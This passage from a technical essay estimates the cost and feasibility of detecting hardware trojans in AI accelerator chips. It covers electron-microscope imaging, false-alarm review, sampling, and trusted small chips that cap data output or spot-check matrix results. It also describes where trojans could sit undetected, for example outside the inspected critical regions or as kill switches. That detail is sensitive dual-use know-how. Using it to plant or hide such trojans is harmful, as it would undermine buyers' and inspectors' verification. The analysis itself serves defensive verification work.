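Dividing the number of pixels by the time gives about 760 million pixels per second, or 8.3 million per beam. Each pixel gets about 0.12 microseconds, a seventeenth of the time assumed for the single beam, so part of the speed comes from accepting noisier images. With 3.5-nanometre pixels, the finest wires would be only three pixels wide. Imaging with 1-nanometre pixels at the same rate would take 12 days per level.

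Smaller pixels don't necessarily show smaller details. ZEISS (2015) gave the resolution of an earlier 61-beam model as 4 nanometres. If the current model's beams are no sharper, most of the benefit of 1-nanometre pixels would come from lower noise, because a beam would spend 12 times as long on each piece of wire.

The company has also built a microscope with 331 beams. Riedesel, Müller and colleagues tested it on a delayered graphics processor in *Extending Multibeam SEM Technology to 331 Beams*. It captured a hexagonal field 252 micrometres wide, with 1.7 billion pixels, in 0.6 seconds. An 800-square-millimetre die would need about 19,000 such pictures and some three hours of exposure per level, not counting the time to move the sample between pictures. The pixels were 5 nanometres wide, so the finest wires would be only about two pixels across.

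The table multiplies each speed by 31 levels and two dies.

| Method | Pixel width | One level of one die | All levels of both dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bochum speed at 28 nm | Suited to 28 nm | 3.4 years | 210 years |
| One beam, 2 microseconds per pixel | 1 nm | 51 years | 3,100 years |
| 91 beams | 3.5 nm | 1 day | 62 days |
| 91 beams, same pixel rate | 1 nm | 12 days | 2.1 years |
| 331 beams, exposure only | 5 nm | 3 hours | 8 days |

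With multi-beam microscopes, the imaging takes months or a few years, and an inspector could shorten it further by running several microscopes at once. The X-ray scans described earlier would take centuries to cover the same area at comparable detail.

The speeds for 91 and 331 beams come from the manufacturer, ZEISS. It advertises the 91-beam model for detecting built-in backdoors, but nobody seems to have published a search for trojans that used either microscope. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) reports only successful preliminary tests of the data processing needed for reverse engineering.

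### Samples, preparation and data

Exposing each layer evenly may be harder than photographing it. The die is about 28 millimetres on a side, and its finest metal layers are only tens of nanometres thick, so an inspector has to keep the surface flat to within roughly 10 nanometres to see one layer across the whole die. That is like levelling a field 2.8 kilometres wide to within a millimetre.

Even a reliable process would use up several chips. If each level has a 95% chance of surviving the grinding undamaged, the chance of getting through all 31 is 0.95^31, or 20%. The inspector could fill in a ruined level from another copy, but only if both contain the same circuit, which they may not if the factory altered only some of the chips. Cutting the die into smaller pieces makes each one easier to keep flat but destroys a strip of circuitry along every cut.

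The researchers cited earlier recommend anywhere from several samples to as many as 100. Five Rubins would cost $275,000 and 50 would cost $2.75 million. Dies on their own would be much cheaper. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the processor silicon makes up less than 15% of the Blackwell B200's production cost, or under $1,000. A cooperative supplier could therefore provide plenty of dies for practice at little cost. The inspector would still have to take the final samples from the delivered accelerators, because a dishonest supplier would hand over clean dies.

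Imaging the chip would produce a large but not unprecedented amount of data. At 3.5 nanometres and one byte per pixel, images of one level of one die take up 65 terabytes, and images of all levels of both dies take up about 4,000. At 1 nanometre per pixel, the total is about 50,000 terabytes. For comparison, ZEISS reports that Harvard researchers used its microscope to collect 1,400 terabytes of images from one cubic millimetre of human brain.

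Processing the images also takes computing time. Dorschel and colleagues needed 20 hours on a laptop to extract the contacts from their 28 nm images and about an hour to run the detector. If half of Rubin's transistors are in logic gates and the average gate has four, the two dies contain 42 billion gates, nearly 29,000 times the number of cells in the 28 nm chip. At the same speed per cell, one laptop would need about 600,000 hours. A thousand computers could finish in 25 days, which would cost about $120,000 at 20 cents per computer per hour.

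### Ten million false alarms

The Bochum software wrongly flagged 360 of the 28 nm chip's 1,467,851 cells. At that rate, 42 billion gates would produce 10.3 million false alarms. A reviewer who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 86 years.

Dorschel's newer detector would reduce this. It raised 91 false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. With the original 17 for added cells, the total is 108, which corresponds to 3.1 million in Rubin, or 26 years of work. But neither team has tested its software on a 3 nm chip, where the false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower.

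The wiring would be even harder to inspect. The best model for reading metal lines, by Gehrmann and colleagues, made electrically significant mistakes in 0.62% of lines when tested on chips like those it was trained on. Each of the 42 billion gates sends its output through at least one wire. Even if every connection were a single line, the model would make about 260 million mistakes, which would take a reviewer almost 2,200 years to check. Many connections run through several layers, so the actual number of mistakes would be higher.

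To prioritize alarms, Dorschel and colleagues suggest ranking the cells by how much better the expected type fits than any alternative, then reviewing the least certain ones first. This leaves the fewest missed changes for a given amount of work. However, two cell types with identical contacts always fit equally well, so on a chip with many inverters and buffers, normal cells could fill the top of the list.

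### The total bill

The table gives the cost of two inspections. The cheaper one copies the Bochum method and images only the transistor level of both dies, from the back, with 91 beams and 3.5-nanometre pixels. The other images all 31 levels with 1-nanometre pixels. Both estimates assume that the preparation works at this scale and that the buyer has a trusted layout file, which a customer of Nvidia does not.

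ZEISS lists no price for its microscope, so the estimate assumes $10 million to buy one or $10,000 a day to rent one. It also assumes $200,000 per person per year, $30 per terabyte of storage and two copies of all data. The estimate for the full inspection multiplies the computing cost by the number of levels.

| | Transistor level | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators destroyed | $0.3 million (5) | $2.8 million (50) |
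| Microscope | $0.3 million (rented for a month) | $10 million (bought) |
| Preparation equipment | $0.2 million | $5 million |
| Computing and storage | $0.1 million | $6.7 million |
| Engineers | $1 million (5 person-years) | $12 million (60 person-years) |
| Review of flagged cells | $17 million | $17 million |
| Review of wiring mistakes | None | $434 million |
| Total | About $19 million | About $490 million |

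About 90% of the cost in both columns is for people to review false alarms. Without this review, inspecting the transistor level would cost about $2 million and the full inspection about $36 million. A more expensive microscope would therefore pay for itself if its sharper images reduced false alarms even modestly.

Automating the review would save the most. If an AI model could classify a flagged spot for one cent, reviewing all 270 million would cost $2.7 million. If it passed one in a thousand to a person, those 270,000 would take a little over two years of work. The full inspection would then cost about $40 million. The model would also have to detect the few real changes among the hundreds of millions of harmless ones, and the inspection would be much less useful if the model missed half of the real ones.

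The totals are rough, since several entries are guesses and the error rates come from older chips. If they are about right, a government or a large cloud company could afford to inspect one accelerator's processor dies, with software doing most of the review. The inspection might not find every trojan, though. The cheaper version misses rerouted upper wiring, altered doping and look-alike cells. The more expensive one should show the rerouted wiring but would need the special imaging described earlier to detect the altered doping.

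### Inspecting less of the chip

The upper wires are much wider than the lowest ones, so an inspector doesn't need 1-nanometre pixels on every level. A 4-nanometre pixel covers 16 times the area of a 1-nanometre pixel. If only 11 levels (the transistors, the five lowest metal layers, and the vias and contacts among them) need 1-nanometre pixels, and 4-nanometre pixels are enough for the other 20, the imaging time falls by about 60%, from 760 days to 300.

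The analysis is easier because Rubin contains 224 copies of a processing block that Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor. If the copies take up half the processor silicon, each covers about 3.6 square millimetres, and imaging one level of one copy at 1 nanometre takes a little over an hour.

Comparing the copies would rule out many false alarms, because dust and noise rarely affect the same place in two of them. But a trojan in a single copy would look like dust or noise, and a trojan in the shared drawing of the block would appear in all 224. The inspector therefore has to check one copy against the trusted layout and all the others against that copy, which reduces the analysis but still requires imaging every copy.

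Inspecting only the parts that control the chip and protect its secrets reduces the work most. These include the circuits that check firmware, store keys, encrypt data and decide which program may use which memory. If they took up 2% of the logic, the Bochum rate would give about 206,000 false alarms among the cells, which one person could check in less than two years. The wiring mistakes would fall to 5.2 million, which would still take one person 43 years.

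An attacker can place a trojan outside that 2%, however, and whether this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A trojan that steals data has to get it out of the chip. If it sits in a processing block and requests another customer's data, an intact memory controller should deny the request. If the block is already working on the secret data, the trojan can hide parts of it in the block's normal output, which the controller would allow. The attacker still needs a way to collect that output.

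Sabotage does not need such a path. A trojan in one processing block could change a result whenever a secret number appears in the data. With 224 blocks, the altered one would do about 0.4% of the work, which is enough to spoil a long calculation that depends on every step. A trojan could also stop the whole chip by making a block hang or by connecting power to ground, which could happen anywhere because power wiring runs throughout the chip. Inspecting only the critical regions therefore protects better against theft than against a kill switch.

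A coarse first scan could cover the rest. With pixels 10 nanometres wide, 91 beams would image one level of one die in about three hours. A four-transistor gate would be about 14 pixels across, which might be enough to notice a gate at a site the layout leaves empty. The scan would not show the finest wires and probably would not distinguish similar cells. An inspector could combine it with a detailed scan of the critical regions, but a few swapped cells elsewhere would go unnoticed.

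For a future chip with power wiring on the back, even transistor-level inspection would cost more, because the inspector would have to remove that wiring first.

### What companies already sell

Commercial laboratories regularly take AI accelerators apart, but their customers want to know who made a chip, how it works and what it costs to produce, not whether it contains a trojan.

In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI accelerator, and finished its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples.

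This kind of work could expose an unexpected die in the package or a processor from the wrong factory, but it is much less likely to expose a change to a few gates. TechInsights' *nVIDIA Blackwell GB100/GB102 Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the manufacturing process, important dimensions, a summary of the functional blocks, a gate count and an analysis of the memory. A block's gate count can show roughly how much logic it holds, but it would hardly reveal 21 extra gates among billions.

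TechInsights' *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) goes into more physical detail. TechInsights used scanning and transmission electron microscopes to study the structures and materials of Blackwell's die. The purpose is to show how the factory builds transistors and wires, which requires examining only a few well-chosen places. The report appeared in November 2025, seven months after the company's first findings on the same accelerator.

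Yole Group's *NVIDIA GB10 APU TSMC CoWoS-R* covers a smaller Nvidia processor for desktop computers. Yole's analysts opened the package, delayered the die and used X-rays and electron microscopes. They reconstructed the manufacturing steps and estimated the selling price. None of these companies describes its report as a cell-by-cell comparison with a trusted layout.

Prices are mostly confidential. TechInsights refers buyers to its sales team in *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*. Its Japanese branch lists a price for one product, a database of component costs, at about 3 million yen (roughly $20,000) a year. This is not the price of an accelerator teardown, and a full search for trojans would be a much larger job than either product.

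### Many chips, or one small trusted chip

A clean result for one Rubin applies to the others only if the factory treated them all alike. If 1% carry a trojan, a single random sample is clean 99% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one infected chip, the buyer needs 299 samples, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 0.05. The accelerators alone would cost $16.4 million and fill more than four racks. Inspecting each one at the transistor level for $19 million would bring the total to about $5.7 billion. With automated review at $2 million per chip, the total would be about $600 million. This sample size gives a 95% chance of detection only if the inspection never misses a trojan in a sampled chip.

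The alternative is to leave the accelerator untrusted and trust only a much simpler chip. Kütt and Glaser (2019) proposed this for nuclear disarmament in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. A computer therefore has to process the data and show only the verdict. The country that owns the warhead worries that the computer will leak the measurement, and the inspectors worry that it will give a false answer.

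Kütt and Glaser built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Its manufacturer could hardly have planned a backdoor for inspections decades later. The processor has only about 3,500 transistors, with features about 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. At one minute per transistor, a person could check them all in 58 hours. Someone could still put a modern copy with a trojan into an old package, but both sides could buy many old processors and open a random selection to check for this.

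A trusted chip can be newer than that. The Bochum team got its best results on a 65 nm chip with more than 570,000 cells, which is enough for a simple processor that stores keys or signs messages.

Such a trusted chip could limit what a compromised accelerator can do. If it sat on the only connection to the outside, it could cap the amount of data that leaves just by counting bytes. A system that answers in text might need only 40 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 290 days, even if a trojan in the accelerator controlled every byte sent.

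The trusted chip could not secure the fast connections in the same way. According to Nvidia, Rubin's links to other GPUs have a bandwidth of 3,600 gigabytes per second, far more than a small chip on an old node can handle. The trusted chip would instead have to secure the boundary of a whole group of accelerators, and everyone would have to be sure that no other cable or radio link crosses it.

Checking results is possible to a limited extent. AI accelerators spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check whether C is the product of A and B, the trusted chip can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether

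A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, each test fails at least half the time, so 20 independent tests miss an error at most about once in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, each test takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product. A trusted chip that does a billion multiplications per second would need six seconds for all 20 tests. At its advertised peak of 50 million billion operations per second, Rubin computes the product in about 40 microseconds, so the trusted chip could check only one in 150,000 of Rubin's products. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when C is right, and the trusted chip would have to allow for this without accepting deliberate errors.

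Random checks would catch a trojan that corrupts many results but probably not one that changes a single result at a chosen moment. They also can't stop a trojan from switching off the accelerator. A buyer mainly worried about a kill switch would get more protection from spare accelerators made by another manufacturer than from a trusted chip beside the original.
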